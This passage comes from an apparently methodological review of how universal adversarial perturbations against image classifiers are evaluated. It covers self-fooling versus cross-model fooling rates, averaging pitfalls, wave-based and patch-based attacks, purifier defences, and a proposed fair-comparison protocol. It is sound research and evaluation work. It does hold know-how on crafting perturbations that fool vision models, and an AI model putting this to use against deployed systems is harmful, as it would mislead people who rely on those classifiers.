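The cosine loss still comes first in every column, so a reader could have picked the best method from the self-fooling rates alone. The least-likely-class loss is second, but only 1.6 points ahead of negative cross-entropy, which beats it on DenseNet-121. The survey gives one rate per cell, with no repeated runs, so those two are best treated as tied. The feature-activation loss drops by much too large a margin to attribute to variation between runs.

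A likely reason for the collapse is that this loss excites every convolutional layer, including the deep ones. *TRM-UAP* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) argues that early layers respond to generic features and deep layers to features specific to the network. If so, exciting VGG-19's deep layers would work very well on VGG-19 but have little effect on a ResNet.

### One relative in the average

The six losses rank in the same order on VGG-16 as on VGG-19, the crafting model. Fooling rates on VGG-16 count as cross-model rates, but for comparing these losses, they add almost nothing to the rates on VGG-19.

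Weng and colleagues include VGG-16 in their average over other networks, which raises the average fooling rate for the feature-activation loss from 30.1% to 45.3%. The pattern fools VGG-16 on 91% of images and the three unrelated networks on 26% to 37%, so the higher average wrongly suggests moderate transfer. Including VGG-16 also puts feature activation ahead of the margin loss, although the margin loss does better on all three unrelated networks. The least-likely-class loss drops back to third.

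Including the fooling rate on the crafting model distorts an average in the same way, as the averages in the 2020 replication showed. But leaving that model out is not enough to prevent the distortion if the average still includes a closely related model.

### A case where the rankings agree

With ResNet-50 as the crafting model, the two rankings are nearly the same.

| Loss | ResNet-50 (crafting model) | Mean of four other networks |
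|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 94.8% | 71.3% |
| Relative cross-entropy | 92.4% | 61.5% |
| Negative cross-entropy | 91.8% | 59.9% |
| Margin | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Least-likely class | 84.8% | 57.3% |
| Feature activation | 78.5% | 35.1% |

Only one of the 15 pairs of losses changes order, and those two losses are 0.2 points apart on the other networks. One of the four other networks, ResNet-18, is related to ResNet-50, but removing it doesn't change the order. When perturbations are crafted on ResNet-50, the feature-activation loss is already weak on that model. Weng and colleagues attribute this to ResNet-50's residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it).

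Self-fooling rates can therefore rank methods correctly, as in the ResNet-50 column, but the VGG-19 column is misleading. A tester can't tell these cases apart from the self-fooling rates alone and has to run the cross-model test.

In the same data, changing the test model also reverses the ranking of the crafting models. When patterns are tested on the model used to craft them, their fooling rate averaged over the six losses is 93.1% for VGG-19 and 88.3% for ResNet-50, so VGG-19 seems the better crafting model. On GoogLeNet, which belongs to neither family, the VGG-19 patterns average 36.8% and the ResNet-50 patterns 45.8%. On DenseNet-121, they average 37.2% and 53.2%, respectively.

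For targeted patterns, the choice of test model makes a large difference. When patterns crafted with the margin loss are tested on the network used to craft them, 79.4% of images receive the chosen label for VGG-19 and 77.0% for ResNet-50. On three other networks, the VGG-19 patterns succeed on 0.8% of images and the ResNet-50 patterns on 11.8%.

Adding a defence can also change the ranking. Weng and colleagues tested the ResNet-50 patterns on a system with a purifier, a second network that tries to clean each image before classification. The feature-activation loss, worst in both columns above, then ranked first with 46.5%, while the cosine loss fell to 23.2% and relative cross-entropy to 17.7%. A claim that one method is best should therefore describe the system under attack, including anything that processes the image before the classifier.

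### The ceiling effect

A fooling rate can't go above 100%, so strong methods bunch together near the top, which can hide real differences between them. Take the earlier linear example, with margins spread evenly from 0 to 10 on both models. Suppose one pattern lowers every score on the crafting model by 10 and another lowers every score by 15, and half of each shift carries over to a second model. Both patterns fool the crafting model on every image. On the second model the shifts are 5 and 7.5, so the fooling rates are 50% and 75%, a 25-point difference that doesn't show up on the crafting model.

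The ceiling alone can hide a method's lead but can't reverse it. A reversal like that of the feature-activation loss also requires a smaller share of the effect to carry over to other models. But once the ceiling has brought the methods' rates close together, small differences in settings are enough to change their ranking. Liu and colleagues, who proposed SGA, quote a published rate of 95.0% on VGG-19 for DF-UAP, the method from which the survey took its margin loss. The survey's own run reached 88.7%. With the published rate, the margin loss would rank third on VGG-19 instead of last.

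In the table where SGA takes the lead, the top methods are close together. Four methods published between 2020 and 2023 have average fooling rates of 92.9%, 94.2%, 94.9% and 95.9% on the models used to craft their perturbations. On VGG-16, SGA reaches 98.4% and the next best method 97.5%, a difference of about 425 of the 50,000 validation images.

Those last images are mostly the same from one pattern to the next. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (2021), crafted five patterns on VGG-16 in separate runs, and each failed on between 1,282 and 1,438 validation images. Any two patterns failed on at least 1,028 of the same images, compared with about 35 if the failures were independent. The resistant images tend to contain strong edges and repetitive textures. When fooling rates are this high, the differences between methods depend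 on a small, unusual set of images, so a higher rate is weak evidence about how a pattern will do on a network it fools only half the time.

Fooling rates can also bunch at the bottom. Against a ResNet-50 trained with the stronger of the survey's two kinds of L-infinity adversarial training, all six losses have fooling rates between 10.5% and 12.8%, about what random noise achieves on ordinary networks. Methods are as hard to rank when they all fail as when they all succeed, so the useful test models are those between these extremes.

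### Crafting on other photographs

Weng and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with 20,000 photographs from COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday scenes, in place of the ImageNet images. For five of the six losses, this changed the self-fooling rates by at most 3.4 points on any of the three crafting models, but for the margin loss the rates fell by 8 to 14 points.

The rankings on VGG-19 and on the unrelated networks differ again. Feature activation is second on VGG-19, with a fooling rate of 95.6%, but fifth on the unrelated networks, with 30.3%, ahead of only the weakened margin loss. The least-likely-class loss rises from fifth to third, a smaller move than with ImageNet images. So the main reversal doesn't depend on one set of crafting images, though the exact order of the middle-ranked methods does depend on which images are used.

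An attacker apparently doesn't need the target's own training images, but Weng and colleagues overstate this when they call universal perturbations "negligibly data-related". COCO and ImageNet both contain ordinary photographs, so comparing them doesn't show whether other kinds of images work as well. When Zhang and colleagues replaced photographs with artificial jigsaw images made of coloured blocks, the fooling rate with the cosine loss fell from 97.4% to 89.5% on VGG-16 and from 90.2% to 65.4% on ResNet-152.

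In the other half of the survey, Weng and colleagues train generators with the same six losses and report that they transfer better than directly optimised patterns. With the feature-activation loss on ResNet-50, for example, the average fooling rate on other networks is 73.7% for the generator and 35.1% for the fixed pattern. By default, however, these generators take each photograph as input and produce a separate perturbation for it. Weng and colleagues call them universal because one trained generator serves all images. The generators' rates therefore can't show that a generator is a better way to make a single fixed pattern. Testing that would require a generator that doesn't take the photograph as input, like Hayes and Danezis's, trained with the same losses.

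### Data-free methods

Authors of data-free methods often present transfer to other networks as the main goal, but their tables don't always measure it.

TRM-UAP refines the feature-activation idea. A convolutional layer's raw outputs include positive and negative values, and most networks discard the negative ones. TRM-UAP strengthens the positive outputs and weakens the negative ones, but only in the earlier layers. On ResNet-152, it ignores the deepest 70% of layers when strengthening positive outputs and the deepest 80% when weakening negative ones. During crafting, it adds the pattern to random noise and jigsaw images, which become more complex as the optimisation proceeds.

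The TRM-UAP paper compares the fooling rates of six methods, each tested on the model used to craft its perturbation, and TRM-UAP has the best average at 86.4%. The paper gives GD-UAP, an older method, an average of 64.7%, although the five rates listed beside it average 70.9%. A second table gives cross-model rates for TRM-UAP but not for the other methods. The direct evidence for better transfer is a chart of the average score difference between the best wrong label and the correct one, which is larger for TRM-UAP than for two rivals in most cases. This is encouraging, but the larger difference can come from images that the rivals also fool, so it doesn't establish a higher fooling rate. The paper also reports its search over how many layers to ignore only as fooling rates on the crafting model, even though ignoring deep layers is meant to improve transfer.

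Zhang and colleagues crafted two jigsaw patterns on VGG-16, one in the usual way and one while randomly resizing the pattern between 112 and 336 pixels. Resizing lowered the fooling rate on VGG-16 from 89.5% to 86.2%, but raised it by 5 to 8 percentage points on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, and by 1 point on the related VGG-19. Someone comparing the two methods only on VGG-16 would therefore reject resizing.

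*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (CVPR 2025) introduces PSP-UAP, a method that adds noise to the developing perturbation, cuts random crops from the result, enlarges them and uses them in place of photographs. It then rotates, rescales or shuffles each crop and gives more weight to the crops that the perturbation disturbs least. According to the paper's supplement, these transformations can slightly lower the fooling rate on the model used to craft the perturbation while raising it on other models.

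The table averages the paper's results over five crafting models (AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet). Perturbations from each were tested on all five. AT-UAP has two versions, one using photographs and the other random noise.

| Method | Uses photographs | Self-fooling average | Cross-model average | Average of all 25 rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | yes | 95.9% | 63.9% | 70.3% |
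| AT-UAP, photographs | yes | 94.9% | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| PSP-UAP | no | 90.0% | 70.4% | 74.3% |
| AT-UAP, noise | no | 88.0% | 59.3% | 65.0% |
| TRM-UAP | no | 86.4% | 60.0% | 65.3% |

SGA's average fooling rate is 6 points higher than PSP-UAP's on the crafting models but more than 6 points lower on the others. PSP-UAP's cross-model lead widens to about 7 points if we exclude perturbations crafted on one VGG network and tested on the other. It has the higher cross-model average for four of the five crafting models, all but GoogLeNet. PSP-UAP uses no photographs and still has the highest cross-model rate in the table, whereas a comparison of self-fooling rates alone would suggest that working without photographs lowers a method's fooling rate by several points.

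The paper's main tables include the crafting model in each row's average, which narrows PSP-UAP's overall lead over SGA from 6.5 points to 4. It also changes the order in one row. For patterns crafted on GoogLeNet, TRM-UAP leads PSP-UAP by 72.8% to 72.4%, but without GoogLeNet's own rate PSP-UAP leads by 70.1% to 69.6%, as the paper points out. These differences of about half a point are too small to show that either method is better, since the standard deviations across five runs are 0.6 to 1.9 points on most of these targets.

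PSP-UAP used a setting tuned separately for each crafting model, which may have helped it. With that setting fixed in the supplement, its cross-model average is still 69.0%, about 5 points above SGA's. The supplement also has one comparison that avoids the averaging problem, in which perturbations crafted on four newer networks are tested on the five older ones. PSP-UAP beats TRM-UAP for all four crafting networks, by 3 to 26 points.

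PSP-UAP's advantage over TRM-UAP mostly disappears on transformers. When both methods craft perturbations on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, PSP-UAP fools that network on 86.6% of images and TRM-UAP on 40.7%. On DeiT3, a vision transformer, the same perturbations have fooling rates of 13.9% and 10.1%, so the lead shrinks from 46 points to 4. Both DeiT3 rates barely exceed those of random noise on ordinary networks.

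When crafted on DeiT3, PSP-UAP's pattern fools DeiT3 on only 9.5% of images but fools the five older convolutional networks on 43.1% on average. Both methods were designed for convolutional networks and evidently fail to fit the transformer, so here the fooling rate on the crafting model understates how well the pattern fools other models.

### Test models in 2026

Recent work on transfer generally covers more kinds of network. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of per-image attacks, crafts on ResNet-50 by default and tests on four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. Its budget is 16 brightness levels, so its rates aren't comparable with the universal ones above. *Off the Rails* crafts a universal pattern on each of four driving planners and tests it on the other three, which gives 12 combinations.

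*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports an attack's success rate on the model used to craft it but leaves that rate out of the average. One per-image attack, crafted on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16, succeeds on 100% of images on ResNet-50, 41.0% on ConvNeXt-B, and 33.4% and 16.2% on the transformers Swin-B and ViT-B. The published average is 30.2%. Including ResNet-50 would have raised it to nearly 48%, higher than the attack's success rate on any of the other three models.

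## How careful papers build a cross-model baseline

Some attacks produce a perturbation without using any network's weights. When judging such an attack against a published universal perturbation, it is fairer to use that perturbation's fooling rate on a network other than its crafting model than to use its published rate. The published rate is the easiest to find, but it is normally a self-fooling rate, which an attacker can reach only with the target's own weights. If the new attack scores lower than that rate, a tester can't tell how much of the gap comes from the method and how much from access to the weights.

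Tsuzuku and Sato built a baseline of this kind and measured the noise floor on four ImageNet networks. They got the main point right, but several smaller choices still favour one side of the comparison or the other.

### An attack made of one wave

Their method, the single Fourier attack, builds on their test of how sensitive networks are to single waves. The attack adds one wave, identical in all three colour channels, to every image. Two whole numbers define the wave by setting how often it repeats across and down the image. The attacker tests the possible waves on a batch of images and keeps the one that changes the most labels.

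An image of 224 by 224 pixels allows 50,176 pairs of numbers, and about half of these give the same wave as another pair, but shifted. An attacker can try them all, whereas the 2017 algorithm has to set 150,528 values. The attacker needs only the label that the network gives each image, not the network's weights or scores.

On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato averaged the fooling rates of four networks at each frequency and used the wave with the highest average against all four. They also tried a signed version, which moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget, turning the smooth stripes into hard-edged ones.

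For the baseline, they tested the six perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published, one for each network in the 2017 matrix, on each of the four networks and kept the best result. They apparently trained the networks themselves, since they added batch normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's outputs) to GoogLeNet and VGG-16 to speed up training. Even the perturbations crafted on GoogLeNet and VGG-16 were therefore tested on networks with new weights and a slightly different design. The table shows the fooling rates at a budget of 10/255.

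| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Single wave | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% | 40.0% |
| Signed wave | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% | 44.3% |
| Best 2017 perturbation | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% | 54.0% |

The published self-fooling rates are 78.9% for GoogLeNet and 78.3% for VGG-16, and the signed wave falls short of them by 35 and 25 points. It falls short of the cross-model baseline by 1.4 and 11.5 points. Tsuzuku and Sato call the two methods comparable, which is fair for GoogLeNet but generous for the other three networks, where the signed wave trails the baseline by 10 to 17 points.

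A baseline has to be measured on the same trained networks as the new method's results, so Tsuzuku and Sato could not have taken theirs from the 2017 matrix. In that matrix, the best pattern crafted on another network fools GoogLeNet on 56.5% of images and VGG-16 on 73.5%. On their versions of these networks, the best of all six patterns does about 10 points worse, even though the six include patterns crafted on GoogLeNet and VGG-16.

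### Which side the design favours

Keeping the best of six favours the old perturbations. The 2017 matrix shows roughly how much: the best pattern from another network beats the average one by 5 points on GoogLeNet and by 25 on VGG-16, where the VGG-19 pattern transfers very well. An attacker who couldn't query the target wouldn't know which of the six to use, so this baseline is demanding.

The choice of frequency favours the new method, because Tsuzuku and Sato chose the wave on the same four networks that they used for the test. The wave had to serve all four networks at once, while the baseline could use a different pattern for each, but it also came from about 25,000 candidates rather than six. A simple repair would be to choose the frequency on three networks, test it on the fourth and repeat this for each network in turn. The rates would probably fall only a little, since the networks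 are sensitive to similar frequencies. (The search also used a budget of 20, so the chosen wave may not be quite the best one at 10.)

On smaller datasets, Tsuzuku and Sato chose a separate frequency for each network. On CIFAR-10, for example, the wave fools a WideResNet on 82.3% of images. That rate applies to an attacker who can query that particular network, so it isn't comparable with the rate of a pattern made without access to the target.

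The same experiments show why each network needs its own random-noise baseline. The wave fools a WideResNet on 90.2% of handwritten digit images, but random noise alone fools it on 55.8%. A VGG network trained on house numbers has a fooling rate of 0.0% with both. It could be extremely robust or giving every image the same label, in which case no perturbation would change its output. Its accuracy on clean images would show which.

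Shared training data may be another advantage for the old perturbations. The models used to craft them and the four test networks were all trained on ImageNet, whereas the wave needs no crafting model. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, tried to measure this advantage. They collected about 2 million images from Flickr, Google and similar services, trained their own networks on up to 25 categories of these images, and used groups of these networks to train generators of universal perturbations. They then tested the perturbations on standard ImageNet networks.

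With one group of four crafting networks, the perturbations lowered the targets' accuracy by 58.1 points on average. When standard ImageNet networks of the same four designs replaced them, the drop was 71.9 points. For two other groups, the differences were 4 and 10 points. The comparison is confounded because the ImageNet networks had also learned 1,000 categories from many more images, which may have made them better crafting models. Still, Jalwana and colleagues are right that a test in which every network has learned from the same images is weak evidence about a target with private training data.

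### Why nobody doubled the old perturbations

Tsuzuku and Sato also tested their waves at a budget of 20, where the signed version fools the four networks on 62.5% to 79.0% of images. They give no rate for the 2017 perturbations at this budget, explaining that doubling every value in those patterns might have given their own method an unfair advantage.

Doubling a finished pattern from the 2017 algorithm probably gives a weaker pattern than crafting one for the larger budget, because the algorithm clips to the budget during crafting. In the earlier clipping example, doubling the clipped entries gives 20, −20 and 10. With a budget of 20 from the start, the algorithm would have kept the unclipped 13, −12 and 5 and continued adjusting them in whatever direction fooled more images. A wave has the same shape at any size, so doubling it doesn't have this disadvantage.

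Leaving out a doubtful baseline was reasonable, but it left only noise to compare with the fooling rates at a budget of 20. A hurried reader might compare the signed wave's 74.1% on GoogLeNet at a budget of 20 with the old perturbation's 45.5% at 10. Running the 2017 algorithm again with a budget of 20 would have provided the missing baseline.

A rescaled perturbation isn't always weaker than one crafted at the test budget, though. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained the generator method GAP at budgets from 4 to 32 and tested each generator at every budget. The generators trained at 8 to 16 did best, even when the test allowed larger changes. They made a separate perturbation for each image, so the result may not hold for one fixed pattern. A tester who is unsure can run both the rescaled and the freshly crafted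 perturbation and use the stronger one as the baseline.

### The Deepception comparison

Ouarti and Carmona's *Out of the Black Box* (2018) also compared a method that needs no weights with a published universal perturbation, but it tested the perturbation on the model used to craft it. The paper's attack, Deepception, hides faint copies of a small picture patch in an image. It tries the patch at different positions on a grid, reads the network's probabilities, and looks for an arrangement that makes another label more probable than the original by lowering the original's probability.

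On 100 random validation images, Deepception changed 88 of VGG-19's labels, and the 2017 universal perturbation for VGG-19 changed 75.

With so few images, luck could explain part of the difference. If each attack had used its own 100 images, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 5.4 points

But both attacks used the same images, so the error depends on how many images only one of them fooled. Let *b* be the number that only Deepception fooled and *c* the number that only the universal perturbation fooled. For *n* images, the standard error is

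√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n* ) / *n*

Here *b* − *c* is 13. Deepception failed on 12 images, so *c* is between 0 and 12, and the standard error is between 3.4 and 5.9 points. Even with the largest standard error, the lead is more than two standard errors, so it is probably not luck. Its size is much less certain, since the 95% interval could be as wide as about 1 to 25 points.

In their discussion, Ouarti and Carmona also compare their 88% with a rate of 85% from the 2017 paper, a lead of only 3 points. The 85% seems to be the 84.5% that the VGG-19 perturbation reached under the L2 budget. If so, it comes from a different perturbation than the one that scored 75%.

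Testing on VGG-19 favours the universal perturbation, which was crafted on that network. In the 2017 matrix, perturbations crafted on unrelated networks fool VGG-19 on only 40% to 46% of images. Deepception's lead could well have been larger on a network that neither method had used.

Almost everything else favours Deepception. It arranges its patches separately for each image and can keep adding them until it succeeds, while the universal perturbation is a fixed pattern tried once per image. Ouarti and Carmona used VGG-19 to find the patches, picked a mountain-bike patch because it performed well, and set its transparency on 100 validation images. They also didn't apply the same size limit to both attacks. On a four-by-four grid, Deepception fooled only 30% of images at the chosen transparency, and adding more patches raised the rate.

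The result therefore can't show that a network-independent pattern beats one crafted on the target. A fair comparison for Deepception would be with other per-image attacks that use the network's output probabilities, under the same query count and limit on perturbation size. To compare it with a universal perturbation, a tester could fix one arrangement of patches, add it to every image, and test both patterns on networks that weren't used to craft either one.

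### Equal size in more than one norm

Two perturbations with the same L-infinity budget can differ greatly in L2 size. In *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) studied how much this affects transfer. They compared seven per-image attacks that differ only in their optimiser, using a budget of 16 brightness levels. They crafted the perturbations on four networks and tested them on nine others.

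Chen and colleagues expressed the total size as the root mean square change per pixel value, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values. At this budget, it can be at most 16. A standard iterative attack reached about 7, while versions with momentum, which carry part of each step into the next, reached about 12. Attacks with larger L2 sizes generally transferred better, and adding a term that rewarded a larger L2 size made every attack transfer better. When the researchers stopped every attack at a root mean square change of 15, nearly all transferred equally well.

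A difference in L2 size can be mistaken for a better method, although attacks that differ in their loss or crafting images might still perform differently at equal L2 size. Chen and colleagues recommend matching the L2 size as well as the L-infinity budget, and reporting both.

A smooth wave with a peak of 10 has a root mean square change of about 7.1, while the signed version has 10, the largest possible for that peak, so its L2 size is 41% greater. The signed wave's fooling rates are also 1.4 to 9.5 points higher, and some of that gain may come from size alone. But at the doubled budget, signing the wave slightly lowered the rate on ResNet-50 and DenseNet, so size can't be the whole explanation. The 2017 perturbations can't have a larger L2 size than the signed wave, so any difference in size favours the wave.

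### Equal tuning and enough steps

A new method can also win because it received more careful tuning or more computation. The 2022 study by Zhao and colleagues found an example among per-image attacks that randomly alter the image before computing each gradient. Later attacks of this kind average the gradient over several altered copies, but they had been compared with earlier attacks that used only one.

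When every attack used five copies, the earliest, DI (2019), outperformed the latest, Admix (2021). DI randomly resizes and pads the image, while Admix blends in parts of other images. DI perturbations crafted on ResNet-50 succeeded on 69.8% of images on Inception-v3 and 99.1% on VGG-19, compared with 53.4% and 83.5% for Admix. The original Admix paper had only compared an older attack with and without Admix, which can't show whether Admix by itself is better than that attack.

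The number of optimisation steps can change a ranking too. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, crafted targeted per-image perturbations on ResNet-50 with three losses and tested them on DenseNet-121. Cross-entropy raises the probability of the target label, the logit loss raises its raw score, and Po+Trip uses distances between the network's scores and the original and target labels. The table shows how often DenseNet-121 gave the target label.

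| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

After 20 steps the three losses are almost level, with Po+Trip marginally last, so someone who stopped there would have concluded that the choice of loss hardly matters. After 300 steps, the logit loss leads cross-entropy by 30 points, and Po+Trip leads cross-entropy by 12.

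However, the 2022 study found that untargeted attacks with momentum peaked within about ten steps, and that more steps could then make them worse on other networks. It recommends plotting the success rate against the number of steps to show whether an attack has finished improving and whether it has begun to overfit the model used to craft it.

Papers on universal perturbations differ in how many competing methods they rerun. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* reran only SGA for its comparison of self-fooling rates and copied the other methods' rates from their papers. This saves computation, but copied rates can differ for reasons unrelated to the method, as the reruns of the 2017 algorithm showed.

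Dai and Shu reran the 2017 algorithm under the same conditions as their own method and also measured how long each took to reach a given fooling rate. On DenseNet-121, the old algorithm took about 5,100 seconds to reach 60%, and theirs took about 1,500. This matters because a method that is only faster can look stronger when both run for the same short time.

The PSP-UAP paper, *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, handled tuning more carefully. It searched for the best settings of the rival method TRM-UAP for four additional networks. It chose its own method's settings on ImageNet's training images and tested on the validation images. It left AT-UAP out of this comparison because the code wasn't public, which seems better than including a poorly tuned substitute.

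### Easy and hard targets

A ranking of attacks on one easy target may not hold on a harder one. In *On Success and Simplicity*, the logit attack succeeded on 72.5% of images on DenseNet-121 but only 9.4% on Inception-v3. Its lead over cross-entropy was 30 points on DenseNet-121 and 5 points on Inception-v3.

The ranking of attacks can reverse on defended networks. In the 2022 study, CDA, an attack that trains a generator, beat the gradient attack PI on Inception-v3 by 97.8% to 66.0%. Against NRP, a network that cleans images before classification, CDA fell to 3.9% while PI reached 93.3%. Zhao and colleagues point out that NRP was trained on smooth perturbations, the kind that generators make, so it removes these well but removes finer ones poorly.

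Readers should also check which network a defence protects. In the same results, a basic attack crafted on ResNet-50 succeeded on 44% to 80% of images against three undefended convolutional networks, but on 100% against two defences that only preprocess the image. A defended network is unlikely to be easier to fool than every undefended one unless it is ResNet-50 itself, so those two results probably measure how well a perturbation survives preprocessing rather than how well it transfers.

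*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* proposes four stricter tests for per-image attacks:

- An untargeted test with a budget of only 4, in which visible damage to the image is less likely to explain a success.
- A targeted test with a budget of 16, in which the attack has to produce one chosen label.
- A test between a standard network and a robust one of the same architecture, so that a shared architecture can't be mistaken for general transfer.
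- A common set of images that every network in the comparison labels correctly before the attack.

The paper also tried targeted attacks with a budget of 4, but most scored nearly 0%, too low to be useful for ranking. The common set of images would also be useful for universal perturbations. Networks often have low confidence on images they misclassify, and those labels change easily, so a less accurate network can look more fragile than it is. A rate measured only on correctly labelled images differs from the usual fooling rate, so a paper that reports it should give the usual rate too.

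Averaging over many target models can still mislead if the crafting model is one of them. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark designed for fairer comparison, includes the crafting model in its averages. Two of its iterative attacks, VA-I-FGSM and I-FGS²M, average 32.3% and 31.4% and appear to beat the one-step attack FGSM, which averages 30.3%. All three were crafted on ResNet-50, where the iterative attacks succeed on more than 99% of images and FGSM on 49%. Without ResNet-50, FGSM leads with 28.7%, compared with 26.7% for VA-I-FGSM and 25.7% for I-FGS²M.

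The benchmark sensibly recommends reporting how much computation was used and saving perturbed images as ordinary image files before the test, since a real attacker can't submit fractional brightness levels. It also recommends using current versions of the network weights, because newer training has made the popular ResNets harder to fool.

### A protocol for universal perturbations

These recommendations come mostly from per-image attacks, but they carry over to universal ones with few changes. A fair cross-model comparison could proceed as follows:

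1. State what the attacker has: weights, training images, labels or probabilities from the target, and how many queries. Give every method in the main comparison the same access.
2. Divide the networks into three groups, for crafting, tuning and final testing, and keep each family in one group. If VGG-16 is a crafting model, VGG-19 can't be a test network. When there are too few families for this, hold out one family at a time and rotate. At least one test network should have learned from different images.
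3. Divide the images in the same way. Use the tuning images and tuning networks to choose settings, stopping points and the best of several candidates. Open the test images only when these choices are final.
4. Rerun each baseline at the same L-infinity budget, with the same number of tuning attempts, until its rate on the tuning networks stops rising. Report the L2 size of every pattern, and match it where possible.
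5. Publish the full matrix of crafting and evaluation models. Mark the self-fooling rates and keep them out of the averages. Average within each family first, so that a family with five members doesn't count five times.
6. Beside each result, give the evaluation model's noise floor, its accuracy on clean images and the self-fooling rate of a pattern crafted on it. The noise should match the attack in both norms.
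7. Repeat the crafting from several random starts, and give intervals for the variation between images and between runs.

Reporting the self-fooling rate in step 6 still keeps the networks separate, as long as the pattern used to measure it serves only as a reference. The rate shows how often an attacker with the network's weights could have fooled it. Tsuzuku and Sato's table has no row for this rate because they didn't craft patterns on their four networks.

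Step 7 matters because variation between images is usually the smallest source of uncertainty. With 50,000 test images, the 95% interval for one pattern's fooling rate is at most ±0.4 points. In the PSP-UAP paper, the standard deviation between runs is often around 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about ±1.6 points for the average of five runs.

Differences between networks are larger still. The best 2017 perturbation beat the signed wave by 1.4, 9.6, 11.5 and 16.5 points on the four networks, an average of 9.8. If those networks were a random sample of convolutional networks, the 95% interval for the average lead would be about 0 to 20 points. They aren't, so the interval is only a rough guide. To narrow it noticeably, researchers would need to test more families of networks rather than more photographs.

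### A score that allows for noise

Raw cross-model rates are hard to compare between papers because the networks differ in fragility. A normalised score removes some of this difference by measuring how much of a pattern's effect above the noise floor survives on other networks:

score = (cross-model rate − noise floor) / (self-fooling rate − noise floor)

A score of 0 means that the pattern does no better than noise on other networks, and a score of 1 means that it loses nothing. For the 2017 matrix, with a noise floor of 10%, the score is

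(52.3 − 10) / (84.3 − 10) = 42.3 / 74.3 = 0.57

On average, the patterns keep 57% of their effect above noise when applied to another network, or 53% if pairs of related networks are excluded. The table shows some other results with the same noise floor applied.

| Result | Self-fooling average | Cross-model average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm, original matrix | 84.3% | 52.3% | 0.57 |
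| 2017 algorithm, 2020 replication | 71.6% | 38.9% | 0.47 |
| 2017 algorithm, 500 crafting images | 27.1% | 19.8% | 0.57 |
| SGA | 95.9% | 63.9% | 0.63 |
| PSP-UAP | 90.0% | 70.4% | 0.76 |

The third row shows why nobody should publish this score alone. With 500 crafting images, the 2017 algorithm barely beats noise on other networks, but it scores as well as the original matrix because it is almost as weak on its crafting models. A method could raise its score by getting worse on the crafting model while performing the same on other models.

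The score is also unstable for weak attacks. If the noise floor were 12% instead of 10%, the score for the original matrix would fall only from 0.57 to 0.56, but the score for the 500-image run would fall to 0.52. Papers should therefore measure the noise floor on the same networks as the other two rates and report the score beside those rates.

For a single evaluation model, the self-fooling rate in the formula should come from a pattern crafted on that model, so that all three rates are measured on the same target. With the published 78.9% as a stand-in for that rate, the signed wave scores 0.51 on GoogLeNet and the best 2017 perturbation scores 0.53. Both scores are approximate because the 78.9% comes from a GoogLeNet with different weights and no batch normalisation.

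## When the crafting model is the right model to test on

A self-fooling rate can be a good measurement. In the 2017 matrix, the GoogLeNet pattern changes 78.9% of GoogLeNet's labels on new images, and an attacker who has GoogLeNet's weights can expect about the same success rate. It is therefore reasonable to object to calling such a rate "inflated".

### The attacker who has the weights

The objection runs as follows:

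1. A fooling rate belongs to a pattern, a network and a source of images together. No pattern has a fooling rate of its own.
2. Some attackers have the target's weights.
3. The worst such an attacker can do with a universal perturbation is the highest fooling rate that any pattern within the budget reaches on that network.
4. A self-fooling rate on new images comes from a pattern that this attacker could actually make, so the worst case is at least that bad.

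Except by chance, a self-fooling rate on new images can't overstate a network's worst case, and it often understates it. On the five networks where Liu and colleagues compared methods, the 2017 algorithm averages 79.0% and their own method, SGA, averages 95.3%. Treating the older figure as the worst case therefore underestimates it by at least 16 points.

The most disputed step is the claim that some attackers have the model's weights. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, call white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because owners usually guard their weights closely. That is fair for many commercial services, but other systems run public networks, and weights can leak. The claim therefore holds for some targets, and a tester has to say which.

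The argument is sound, and 78.9% is the right fooling rate for an attacker who has GoogLeNet's weights. The mistake is to add a fifth step, usually unstated, and assume that the pattern will fool about as many images on an untested network. The first step already rules this out. The GoogLeNet pattern averages 42.9% on the other five networks in the matrix, so 78.9% is 36 points too high as a forecast for them.

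### The opposite mistake with defences

Research on defences can go wrong in the other direction. A defence usually changes the network, by retraining its weights or adding layers, so a pattern crafted before the change no longer comes from the model under test. Write *r*(old, new) for the fooling rate of a pattern crafted on the undefended network and tested on the defended one. The drop that a tester sees with old patterns then splits in two:

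*r*(old, old) − *r*(old, new) = [ *r*(old, old) − *r*(new, new) ] + [ *r*(new, new) − *r*(old, new) ]

The first bracket is the protection that remains when the attacker crafts a new pattern on the defended network, and the second is the protection that is lost. Even a useless defence could produce a large second bracket. For example, retraining a network from another random start, with no defence at all, would probably make old patterns less effective, since Park and colleagues found that universal patterns transfer poorly between two such networks.

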